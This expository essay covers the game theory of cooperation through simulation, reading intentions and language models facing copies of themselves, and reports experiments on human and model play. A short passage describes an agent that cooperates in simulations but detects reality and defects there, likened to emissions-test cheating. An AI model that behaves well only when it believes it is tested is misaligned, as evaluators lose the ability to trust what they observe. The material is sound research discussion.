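An agent who has seen two games knows that there are two levels below her. She can't tell how many levels are above her, because reality would look the same to her as another simulation. However many games she has seen, the probability that there are n levels above her is pⁿ(1 − p), so she is real with probability 1 − p.

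Thirders and most halfers agree on this figure. When the predictor sometimes ran a copy of the chooser, they disagreed because the copy and the original could both face the same choice with the same information. Here, players at different levels of a single run have seen different numbers of games, so they are never in the same position.

### Why this is a repeated game

Kovarik and colleagues show that the table describes a repeated game in which only the last round counts and nobody knows which round is last, and that this game is equivalent to an ordinary repeated game. The proof compares how much each round matters.

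1. With recursive simulation, there are exactly t simulations with probability pᵗ(1 − p). Round t + 1 is then the real one, and it pays in full.
2. In a repeated game that continues with probability p after each round, round t + 1 takes place with probability pᵗ. If every round pays 1 − p times the usual amount, this round contributes pᵗ(1 − p) times that amount on average.
3. The weights are the same, so any pair of strategies earns the same expected payoffs in both games. An infinitely repeated game that multiplies the value of each later round by p also gives these weights.

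In the giving game, suppose Ann and Ben both follow a *grim trigger* strategy: each pays unless someone has kept in a game they have seen. If Ann pays, she expects 2. If she keeps, she gets 3 if she is real. If she is simulated, everyone above her sees what she did and keeps, so she gets 0. Paying is at least as good when

2 ≥ 3(1 − p), or p ≥ 1/3.

If Ann pays, the real Ben certainly pays. If she keeps, he pays only if she was real, which has probability 1 − p. So d equals p, and the threshold is again c/b. Ann can therefore have a reason to pay even when she is almost twice as likely to be real as simulated.

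Because of the equivalence, the *folk theorem* for repeated games also applies here. If p is high enough, an equilibrium can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold her to. Mutual payment in the giving game can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can unfair arrangements, such as one in which Ann has to pay while Ben keeps whenever the number of games seen is divisible by ten. Everyone keeping is also still an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to agree to use the device only if each hopes to gain from it. Their theorem holds for any number of players, which gives joint simulation an advantage over programs that simulate each other separately.

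A known limit on the number of simulations destroys cooperation in the giving game. If the limit is four, players who have seen four games know that they are real, so they keep instead of giving. Players who have seen three know that those who have seen four will keep anyway, so they keep too, and the same reasoning applies to players who have seen two, one or none. An uncertain limit need not have this effect. For example, Kovarik and colleagues imagine an employee who has to pull a lever for each new simulation and will eventually lose patience.

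### No special decision theory

A player who follows CDT can accept all of this reasoning. Bobble instructs its assistant before Alice looks, so its instructions cause what she sees. Likewise, a simulated player's act causes what the player simulating it sees on the screen. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with *superrationality*, Douglas Hofstadter's name for cooperating because a similar opponent will probably reason the same way. Superrational players need a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because no information about one player's choice reaches the other.

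Recursive simulation requires simulated players to care about the real payoffs. This was a difficulty for a human participant in Newcomb's problem, but a designer can make an AI agent care about them. Kovarik and colleagues compare this with Adam Elga's story of Dr Evil, whose opponents create simulated copies of him and threaten to torture any copy that does not surrender. An agent who cared only about the real world would not be moved by that threat, but would be moved by the prospect of affecting real payoffs.

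### When the simulation can be wrong

These models assume perfect simulation, and older work suggests that this assumption matters a great deal. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's action removes the advantage of moving first. In the trust game, for example, if Alice were certain that Bobble cooperates, she would treat any report of defection as a mistake and trust Bobble anyway, so Bobble could safely defect.

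Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on excluding random choices. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which players randomise, and when there is little noise, its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. Bobble sometimes defects in this equilibrium, so Alice has reason to believe a report of defection. The laboratory experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

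Suppose Alice's simulation is right with probability q, whatever Bobble does. Bobble is indifferent when she simulates with probability 5/(7q − 1), and with a cost of $7,000 the equilibrium changes as follows:

| Accuracy of the simulation | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 7.0% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| 95% | 88% | 8.6% | $14,300 | $23,900 |
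| 90% | 94% | 10.3% | $12,200 | $22,600 |
| 85.7% | 100% | 11.8% | $10,200 | $21,400 |

Small errors therefore do limited damage, but cooperation collapses below an accuracy of 6/7, or 85.7%, because Bobble would prefer to defect even if Alice always simulated. This threshold is higher than the giving game's 66.7% because Bobble's temptation to defect is much larger here.

It also matters whether Alice can tell that a simulation has failed. Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, let a player buy a signal that may be false. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, model an "oracle" that gives either the right answer or none. Suppose Alice's simulation works half the time. If it otherwise gives a random answer, it is right 75% of the time, which is too low. If it otherwise gives no answer, there is an equilibrium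 in which Alice always simulates, Bobble defects 20% of the time, and Alice trusts Bobble 20% of the time when she gets no answer. She earns $3,000 and Bobble earns $15,000. When failed simulations give no answer, Alice can gain from simulating as long as the simulation works more than 35% of the time.

In recursive simulation, errors accumulate across levels. Suppose each level has a 1% chance of falsely showing someone keeping. Under grim trigger, one such error makes everybody above that level keep. The real players then pay only about half the time when p = 0.99, but 99% of the time when p = 0.5, because there is usually at most one simulation to go wrong. Players still have an incentive to pay as long as p × 0.99 is at least 1/3, so in the giving game it is better to simulate less.

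A more serious error occurs if agents can recognise reality and behave differently there. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests. If Bobble's assistant cooperates in every simulation but recognises reality more than one time in five and then defects, Alice should walk out even after seeing it cooperate in a simulation.

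How easily an agent could tell whether it is being simulated depends on what it can observe. Kovarik and colleagues describe Alice and Bob each submitting a program to decide how much to give to charity. A third person, Cecile, runs the programs through a recursive simulation and donates whatever the outermost programs choose. Each program receives only a list of earlier donations, so it cannot tell whether it is being simulated. If the programs had to make the payments from their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would need to build a convincing copy of the online bank for the simulated runs.

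## People who can partly read each other's intentions

People's faces, voices and words partly reveal their intentions, even though people have no source code for others to run. If Ben can tell, better than chance, whether Ann is the sort of person who would pay him, being that sort of person may earn her money. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea, and psychologists and economists have since measured how well strangers can read each other.

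### Gauthier's translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier answers the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the hardest case for Gauthier, because he wants to show that moral behaviour is rational for each individual. Kuhn (2016) notes in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that game theorists have since disputed whether the dilemma is a suitable tool for moral theory.

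Gauthier compared two kinds of people, as Esmaeili (2021) explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*. A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for her, given what she expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she takes to be constrained maximisers, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would. If people are *opaque*, so that nobody can tell the two kinds apart, straightforward maximisers do better, because they can take advantage of anyone who cooperates. If people are *transparent*, constrained maximisers cooperate only with each other, and straightforward maximisers miss out on the benefits of cooperation. Gauthier thought that real people are *translucent*: others can detect their disposition "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork".

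For translucent people, the result depends on three probabilities:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who recognises her and exploits her.
- f is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Gauthier scales the payoffs so that an exploiter gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each person u″, and mutual defection gives each u′. A constrained maximiser can then expect u′ + fp(u″ − u′) − (1 − f)qu′, and a straightforward maximiser u′ + fq(1 − u′). The constrained maximiser does better when

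p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − f)u′ / [f(u″ − u′)].

On this scale, the giving game's payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 become 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/(2f). If nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, successful recognition must be more than one and a half times as likely as exploitation.

### Why 60% accuracy can be enough

A simpler version uses a single accuracy. Suppose everyone is a conditional cooperator, who pays if she reads the other player as a conditional cooperator too, and each reading is right with probability r. When Ann meets Ben, he pays her with probability r, and she pays him with probability r. She therefore expects 3r − r = 2r. A lone defector never pays, and receives 3 only when the other player misreads him, so he expects 3(1 − r). Conditional cooperation is stable against defectors when 2r ≥ 3(1 − r), or r ≥ 0.6. For other stakes,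 the condition is

r ≥ b/(2b − c).

This agrees with Gauthier's formula. If the two players' readings are independent, p = r² and q = r(1 − r), so p/q = r/(1 − r), which is 1.5 when r = 0.6.

Under Lewis's rule, however, the giving game required an accuracy of 2/3. His rule compares a person who always pays with one who always keeps. A conditional cooperator doesn't always pay. At an accuracy of 60%, she mistakes two in five of her own kind for defectors and keeps her money. Being a conditional cooperator instead of a defector raises her chance of receiving 3 by 2r − 1, just as paying does under Lewis's rule, but it costs her only r on average:

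- Lewis's rule: 3(2r − 1) ≥ 1, so r ≥ 2/3.
- Conditional cooperation: 3(2r − 1) ≥ r, so r ≥ 0.6.

At r = 0.6, the dependence of Ben's act on Ann's disposition is only 0.2, but that is enough because she pays only 60% of the time.

The required accuracy rises when there are more defectors about, since a conditional cooperator then wastes money on those she misreads:

| Share of conditional cooperators | p/q must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
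|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.86 |

With an accuracy of 80%, conditional cooperators do better than defectors only if they already make up more than a sixth of the population. A single conditional cooperator among defectors does worse than they do unless she never misreads anyone. Translucency can therefore sustain cooperation but not start it. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extends Gauthier's model to include accidental exploitation between constrained maximisers. He argues that Gauthier's case may hold only for a single person joining a population whose members follow fixed rules and are not rational actors. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

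Gauthier's model explains why a selfish Ben would reward Ann for being generous, a question the prediction route left open. He does so because others can partly see whether he is the sort of person who rewards generosity, and they pay him more often if he is. Gauthier adds that people therefore have good reason to get better at judging others, and that constraint can look irrational to someone who has neglected this skill.

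### When a change of mind might show

Gauthier's agents reveal what kind of people they are, while the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass considered players who may reveal a change of plan. Game theorists usually assume that Ann can switch from one act to another without affecting what Ben does. Halpern and Pass call Ann a *translucent player* if she believes that Ben might notice the switch, perhaps because she would look guilty, and respond to it. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use this idea in *Translucent Players* to explain why people cooperate with strangers in games they play only once.

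Suppose Ann intends to pay and believes three things. Ben will pay with probability β if she sticks to her plan. If she switches to keeping, he will notice with probability α. If he notices, he will keep his money too. The proof given by Capraro and Halpern (2018), in a fuller version of *Translucent Players*, compares her two options:

1. If she pays, she expects βb − c.
2. If she switches, Ben pays only if he was going to pay anyway and doesn't notice, so she expects (1 − α)βb.
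3. Paying is better when βb − c > (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to αβb > c.

In the giving game, Ann's switch lowers the probability that Ben pays from β to (1 − α)β. This makes d equal to αβ, so αβ must exceed the usual threshold of 1/3. If Ann is sure that Ben means to pay, a detection probability of just over a third is enough to keep her from switching. If she thinks he is as likely to keep as to pay, it must be above two thirds. If she gives him less than a one-third chance of paying, she should switch even if he is certain to notice.

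A follower of CDT can accept this reasoning, because Ann believes that her switch would cause Ben to change his act. The belief need not be true. In a typical experiment the players sit at computers and never see each other, so neither can notice the other's intention to switch. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring their everyday expectations into the laboratory, where these are "arguably inappropriate". They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that pictures of watching eyes make people more generous. Nobody had yet measured α directly, and they propose doing so in future experiments.

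If a population contains people with many different values of α and β, the theory reproduces six patterns that experimenters had already found in four games:

| Game | Cooperation is more common when |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The benefit is larger or the cost is smaller |
| Public goods game: players put money into a pool, which grows and is shared equally | Each dollar returns more, or there are more players |
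| Traveler's Dilemma: two travellers claim for identical luggage, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense | The bonus is smaller |
| Bertrand competition: only the firm with the lowest price sells anything | There are fewer firms, or the minimum price is lower |

The most surprising of these effects is that a translucent player in the public goods game has more reason to contribute in a larger group. If every dollar in the pool returns ρ dollars to each of the N players, she contributes when αβρ(N − 1) > 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, αβ must exceed 1/3 in a group of four but only 0.1 in a group of eleven, because more people might notice if she decided not to contribute, and stop contributing themselves.

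These successes are only moderate evidence for translucency, though they count against some rival theories. One well-known theory, which assumes that players make random mistakes, implies that fewer than half will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but nearly 80% did in an experiment with benefits ten times the cost. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that a theory by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about everyone's total payoff and about the person who does worst, also reproduces all six patterns. Capraro and Halpern expect that several factors contribute to cooperation.

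### Predicting a partner after a conversation

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can actually read each other's intentions. They put 99 strangers into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The participants knew that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each participant also predicted what the other two would do, which produced 198 predictions. The predictions were right more often than chance.

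Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five later ones, three of them their own. In all six, people had a reason to deceive their partners, since a player who means to defect gains by seeming cooperative. Groups of two to four people talked for 10 to 30 minutes. Sparks and colleagues excluded people who said they would defect, because their partners always believed them.

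They reported accuracy as an odds ratio, which is the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation for a partner who cooperates, divided by the same odds for a partner who defects. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions contain no information. If guessers are equally accurate about both kinds of partner, with accuracy r, the odds ratio equals [r/(1 − r)]², and the dependence between the act and the forecast is again 2r − 1. The results for which Sparks and colleagues give separate estimates convert as follows:

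| Experiment | Conversation | Odds ratio | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeannette Brosig's, 2002 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 2.58 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Sparks and colleagues' first | Groups of 3 or 4, 25 minutes | 0.90 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Their second | Groups of 3, 30 minutes | 2.19 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Their third | Groups of 2 or 3, 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All six combined | | 2.19 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

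The combined d of 0.19 is well below the 1/3 that a follower of EDT needs in the giving game. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.34 to 3.57, which corresponds to d between 0.07 and 0.31, so even the top of the range is too low. The true d is probably lower than 0.19, because d is highest for a given odds ratio when guessers are equally accurate about cooperators and defectors, and these guessers predicted cooperation too often. If they had predicted it for 80% of defectors, for example, the same odds ratio would give a d of 0.10.

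An accuracy of 60% is almost exactly what conditional cooperators need in the giving game when nearly everyone cooperates conditionally. But in four of the six experiments, including the original, the benefit of cooperation was only twice its cost, which raises the required accuracy to 67%. The results also varied more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average may not apply to any particular setting. In the third experiment by Sparks and colleagues, which had the highest accuracy, players knew that their partners would learn their choices.

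Raw success rates would overstate how well people predicted each other's choices. In the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues, people who already knew each other predicted correctly 70% of the time. But because most players cooperated and most guessers expected them to, random guesses in the same proportions would have been right 74.5% of the time. In Brosig's experiment, by contrast, the few people who already knew each other predicted perfectly.

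### What talking adds

Better predictions lead to dependence between two players' acts only if the players respond to what they predict. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to find out how much of the cooperation that follows a conversation comes from reading the other person. They recruited 334 people in Amsterdam to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. Mutual cooperation earned each player €8, mutual defection €4, and a lone defector took €12 and left the other with nothing. The pairs met under four different conditions:

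| Meeting | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| After choosing, 10 seconds in silence | 21% |
| Before choosing, 10 seconds in silence | Only slightly higher |
| Before choosing, 2 minutes of talk without promises | 43% |
| Before choosing, 2 minutes of free talk | 77% |

When promises were restricted, players could not say anything that would turn out to be a lie under either choice, even if they meant it. Seeing the other person made little difference on its own, so He and colleagues found no evidence that people cooperate because their partner is no longer anonymous. When promises were allowed, most people made one and most kept it, so a promise also helped the partner predict what the person who made it would do. Using the cooperation rates and the players' stated beliefs, He and colleagues attribute about 74% of the total increase in cooperation to recognising what sort of person the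 partner is, and the other 26% to people's reluctance to break a promise.

That estimate depends partly on how well people *think* they can read each other. If two minutes of talk made everyone more trusting, whoever they met, cooperation would rise but d would stay at 0. Ann needs Ben to become more willing to pay if she will pay, and less willing if she won't. He and colleagues found that players' predictions were somewhat accurate, and that players attended to some cues that were related to their partners' choices. They also separately tested how selfish the players were. Selfish people cooperated much less than others when they had to choose before meeting, but the difference shrank or disappeared in the other conditions. So the impression that a partner is selfish may be a poor guide to what that partner will do after a friendly talk.

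### When people see their own choice in others

Strangers often meet before they know they will have a chance to cooperate. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, recreated this with 105 students in California, who talked for ten minutes in groups of three. The students learned only afterwards that they could keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive $6. They made this choice for each of their two partners, then guessed what the partners had done, earning $1 for each correct guess.

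The students cooperated in 66% of their choices, so someone who always guessed "transfer" would have been right 66% of the time. Their actual guesses were right 109 times out of 206, or 53% of the time. Given how often they guessed each act, they would have been right about 108 times by chance. To convert such figures into d, let q be the share of choices that are cooperative. Then

d = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / 2q(1 − q),

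which gives about 0.01. Manson and colleagues also showed videos of the conversations to people who had not taken part. Those who didn't yet know about the game did slightly better than the students, with a d of about 0.10, but this could still have been luck. Those who knew what they would have to guess had a d of about 0.03.

The students mostly seem to have guessed that their partners had made the same choice they had. Their guess about a partner matched their own choice towards that partner 87% of the time. Psychologists call this *social projection*. The students chose before they guessed, so some of them may have adjusted their guesses to justify their choices. A student who kept the money, for example, may feel better if she believes her partner did too.

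Projection can be reasonable, since in the similarity route a person's own choice is evidence about what similar people will do. But in this experiment it was weak evidence. If the students' guesses largely copied their own choices but were no better than chance, partners' choices can't have been closely connected. Even if every guess that a partner would choose differently from the student was wrong, partners' choices would have matched at most 66% of the time. With 66% of choices cooperative, they would match 55% of the time by chance, so d could not have been above about 0.25, and it was probably close to 0. The students' payoffs required a d of 1/2, because the benefit was only twice the cost.

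A person who treats a match as certain overestimates how much her choice reveals about the other person's. An 87% tendency to expect a match measures how strongly people project, but projecting is justified only to the extent that matches occur more often than chance.

### Cooperating only while the other's choice is unknown

Shafir and Tversky's 1992 research included ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas as well as the computer version of Newcomb's problem. Some players in the Prisoner's Dilemmas already knew their partner's choice. According to Capraro and Halpern, 90% of players defected when they knew what their partner had chosen, compared with 63% when they didn't.

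This is odd if players reason only about consequences, since most of them would defect whatever they learned. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people who cooperate only when they don't know the other person's choice engage in *quasi-magical thinking*, acting as though their choice could influence the other person's even though they know it can't.

Capraro and Halpern explain the same result by translucency. Once Ann knows what Ben has done, she can no longer affect it by changing her mind, so α is effectively 0 and she defects. Before she knows, she may still feel that he could notice a change of mind. But a follower of EDT would behave the same way without believing that Ben could notice anything. Once she knows Ben's choice, it screens off her own, so d drops to 0. Until then, d may be above the threshold.

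The Newcomb experiment helps to separate these explanations. Most participants took one box, although the computer had supposedly made its prediction already and so could not have detected a last-minute change of mind. Translucency can explain this only if people feel observed out of habit, even in a situation where that habit doesn't apply. Evidential reasoning and quasi-magical thinking explain the result more easily, but they are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, because the difference is whether a player regards her choice as a sign or half-feels that it has an effect.

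Roughly one player in ten cooperated even when they knew the other's choice, presumably out of generosity or a sense of fairness, so these explanations need to account only for the additional 27 percentage points of cooperation when the choice was unknown. Some of those additional cooperators may simply have avoided thinking through what they would do in each case.

### Reading a disposition and reading an act

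In the conversation experiments, players talk first and choose later in private. Their partners can read a general disposition, or perhaps an intention formed during the talk, but can't see a later change of mind. An insincere player can therefore do better than a conditional cooperator. If Ann looks like a conditional cooperator but always keeps her money, Ben pays her with probability r and she pays him nothing. She expects 3r, while a sincere conditional cooperator expects 2r. With an accuracy of 80%, these payoffs are 2.4 and 1.6.

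Gauthier's argument therefore has two steps, which MacIntosh distinguishes in *Two Gauthiers?*. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate with similar people, because having it brings the greatest benefit practically attainable. The second is that once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Followers of CDT can accept the first step, since Ann's disposition affects her expression and so affects Ben's decision. They can reject the second, because Ben has already formed his impression by the time she chooses. Submitting a program raised the same issue, but a program cannot reconsider. Gauthier's argument is strongest for people whose dispositions bind them. Among such people, anyone able to defect at the last moment was never a constrained maximiser and has some chance of looking like a defector.

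Followers of EDT face a similar difficulty. Suppose Ben reads Ann's intention correctly 70% of the time, and she carries it out 90% of the time. For an onlooker, the dependence d between her act and his impression is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. But if Ann knows what she intended while they were talking, she learns nothing more from her final act about how she looked to Ben, so d is 0 for her, as in the tickle defence. Psychologists also measure accuracy from an onlooker's point of view.

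It is uncertain how much a person's disposition determines their choice. More than 90% of the students in the small-talk experiment made the same choice towards both partners, which suggests that something stable about them mattered. But they were more likely to cooperate with partners they found attractive. Students who scored higher on a test for callous and manipulative traits were less likely to cooperate with partners who interrupted them often or with whom they had found nothing in common. The students also made systematic mistakes when they tried to read their partners' character. Once Manson and colleagues allowed for the students' own choices, the students expected more cooperation from partners with higher scores on that test, perhaps because such people can be charming.

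Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer developed a theory that emotions such as sympathy and guilt make dispositions readable because they produce facial expressions and gestures that are difficult to fake. Manson and colleagues tested four gestures that an earlier experiment had linked with selfish choices: crossing the arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face. None of the gestures predicted who would defect. Manson and colleagues also point out that if defectors could evolve to produce the right signals easily, the signals would stop being reliable. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes the result as a possible arms race, in which people become better at both detecting and deceiving without either side gaining. Cooperation might then survive with detection only slightly more accurate than chance.

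A last-minute act can matter in the way Halpern and Pass describe only if Ben is watching Ann as she decides and can still change his own choice in response. This may be true of two people bargaining across a table, but it is not true of two players in separate rooms, however well they got to know each other beforehand.

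## Language models facing copies and near-copies

Two instances of the same language model share everything they learned in training, which is far more than the habits of thought two strangers share. When agents built on the same model bargain with each other, each is closer to being the other's replica, in Lewis's sense, than one person could be to another. Agents built on different models may also think alike, because they were trained on overlapping data. Researchers have begun to test whether models cooperate with copies and near-copies of themselves, and the results raise the question of whether the models have good reason to.

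### A number that measures how different two players are

Programs rarely have full access to each other's code outside theory. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what players could achieve with much less information. Each player submits a *policy*, a rule for playing the game. Each policy then receives a single noisy number that measures how different the two policies are, and uses it to decide whether to pay or keep. A trusted mediator might supply the number.

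Their simplest example is the giving game with 1 added to every payoff. Each player chooses a threshold, and her policy is to pay if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If Ann chooses 0.5 and Ben chooses 0.75, the gap is 0.25. Ann then pays when her random amount is at most 0.25, which happens 25% of the time, and Ben pays 50% of the time.

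If both choose a threshold of 1, both always pay. Suppose Ann tries to save money by lowering hers to 1 − x, where x is at most one half. The gap is now x, so her policy pays with probability 1 − 2x and Ben's pays with probability 1 − x. In the giving game she earns

3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x,

which is less than the 2 she had before. Ben's policy becomes less generous half as fast as hers does, so d is in effect 1/2, and that is above the threshold of 1/3. For other stakes, the benefit has to be at least twice the cost.

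Always keeping is still an equilibrium, and so is any shared threshold between 0 and 1. If both players choose 0.4, for example, each gives 40% of the time. The shape of the noise also matters. If it follows a bell curve and the benefit is twice the cost, the players can give at most half the time in equilibrium. With the giving game's stakes, the maximum is about 95%. The amount of noise makes no difference in this example, because players can spread out their thresholds to match it.

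With a suitable measure of difference, giving each policy a single number can support every outcome that full access to code can, including unfair ones. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the measure meets a few natural conditions, the best equilibrium in games like the giving game is unique and gives both players the same payoff. A follower of CDT can accept these results, because her choice of policy affects the number that Ben's policy receives.

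Cooperative equilibria are hard to reach through learning. Two randomly initialised policies that took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended in mutual defection. Oesterheld and colleagues then pretrained policies to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against randomly generated policies. After this pretraining, the same learning process found equilibria with partial cooperation.

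### How models play when they know nothing about each other

Recent language models hardly ever cooperate in a single game unless something in the situation gives them a reason to. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. All six defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length before answering.

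Models differ greatly in how often they cooperate when a game is repeated. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play repeated games against each other and against fixed strategies. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Rates also changed greatly between generations of models from the same company, so knowing that an opponent is a language model is little help in predicting what it will do. Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate whether or not they are similar, so single games are a better test of whether similarity matters.

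### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used the same single Prisoner's Dilemma but added one piece of information. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They also instructed the model to maximise its own points. They tested nine models and took ten samples of each decision, so the rates are rough:

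| Model | Cooperation as reported similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100%, and becomes complete at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts at every score and cooperates slightly more at higher ones |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at 0%, even when the score is 100% |

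With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, a follower of EDT cooperates when d exceeds 1/2. Whether a score of 60% is enough therefore depends on what it means. Some models treated it as the probability that the other player would do the same as they did, which leaves open what the other does otherwise. Most of these models assumed that it would then defect, but in a few cases the model assumed that it would do the opposite. The two readings imply very different thresholds for a score of s:

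| What the other player does | d | Score needed in the experiment | Score needed in the giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with probability s, otherwise defects | s | 50% | 33% |
| Matches with probability s, otherwise does the opposite | 2s − 1 | 75% | 67% |

The models also responded to the stakes roughly as this reasoning predicts. Multiplying all payoffs by 3 or 10 made little difference, since it leaves the ratio of cost to benefit unchanged. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit from 2 to 5 and then to 9, the threshold under the first reading fell to 20% and then 11%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once scores reached between 10% and 30%.

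Another language model checked the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Nearly all of the reasoning appealed to the deciding model's own payoff, and hardly any to the players' combined welfare. Arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. GPT-5.4 mini tended to argue like a follower of CDT, treating the other agent as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. The written reasoning fits the way the choices changed with the payoffs, though such reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines a model's answer.

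Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. In a *similarity equilibrium*, no player expects to gain by switching to another strategy, given that the other player will make the same switch with probability s. This is a Nash equilibrium when s is 0, and when s is 1 the players must choose the strategy that is best if everyone follows it. If both players are keeping in the giving game, Ann expects to gain 3s − 1 by switching to paying, so mutual keeping stops being an equilibrium once s exceeds 1/3. Spohn's theory always allowed mutual keeping because it let the players hold any beliefs that fitted together, whereas here the dependence between their choices is fixed by s, which is set from outside.

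The concept does not describe the models' behaviour equally well in every game. It gives the same 50% threshold for a three-player public goods game, but the models had much more difficulty cooperating there. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept only as a description of behaviour, since a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) would reject it.

### When the score carries no information

In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, the score depends on the policies that the players submit, but in these experiments the researchers set it in advance, so the model's decisions could not change it. Cooperation therefore makes sense only if the model treats its choice as evidence about the other player's choice and the score accurately measures how strong that evidence is.

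Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Some scores came from tests of moral judgement, personality or decision theory. Others came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how an agent will play. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the random scores as noise, yet when the random score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude cooperated when the score was high, whatever its source. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

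Even a fairly obtained score can measure the wrong thing, because models that nearly always give the obvious answer to easy questions will, like Sobel's two prisoners, usually agree even if d is 0.

The researchers next calculated real scores for pairs of models and let the models play each other. When the score was the rate of agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the models almost always defected and gained only 2% of what full cooperation would have added. When each model judged similarity by reading its partner's answers and explanations from the same exam, they gained 62%, because models tended to judge others to be highly similar to themselves, not because they had become more alike. The students had shown a similar tendency when they expected their partners to choose as they had.

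The choices at a reported similarity of 100% show how far belief and dependence can come apart. Leaving out GPT-4o, which randomised, six of the models always cooperated and two never did. Suppose two different models from these eight meet, and both hear that they are completely similar. If one of them cooperates, the other is one of the remaining seven, of which five cooperate. If one defects, six of the remaining seven cooperate. So d is 5/7 − 6/7, or about −0.14. If the models made the same choices in the giving game, they would earn these amounts on average:

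| Partner | Each cooperating model earns | Each defecting model earns |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| A different one of the eight models | 1.14 | 2.57 |

The cooperating models do well against copies of themselves but lose money to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 when the score is false. Most of the tested models were inexpensive, and more capable models may examine the source of a score more critically.

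### Correlated strangers and supposed copies

An opponent can be the same model and still reach a different decision, perhaps because its user has given it other instructions. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) independently varied whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. Their experiments covered seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions. When the other player would reach the same conclusion, the models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy.

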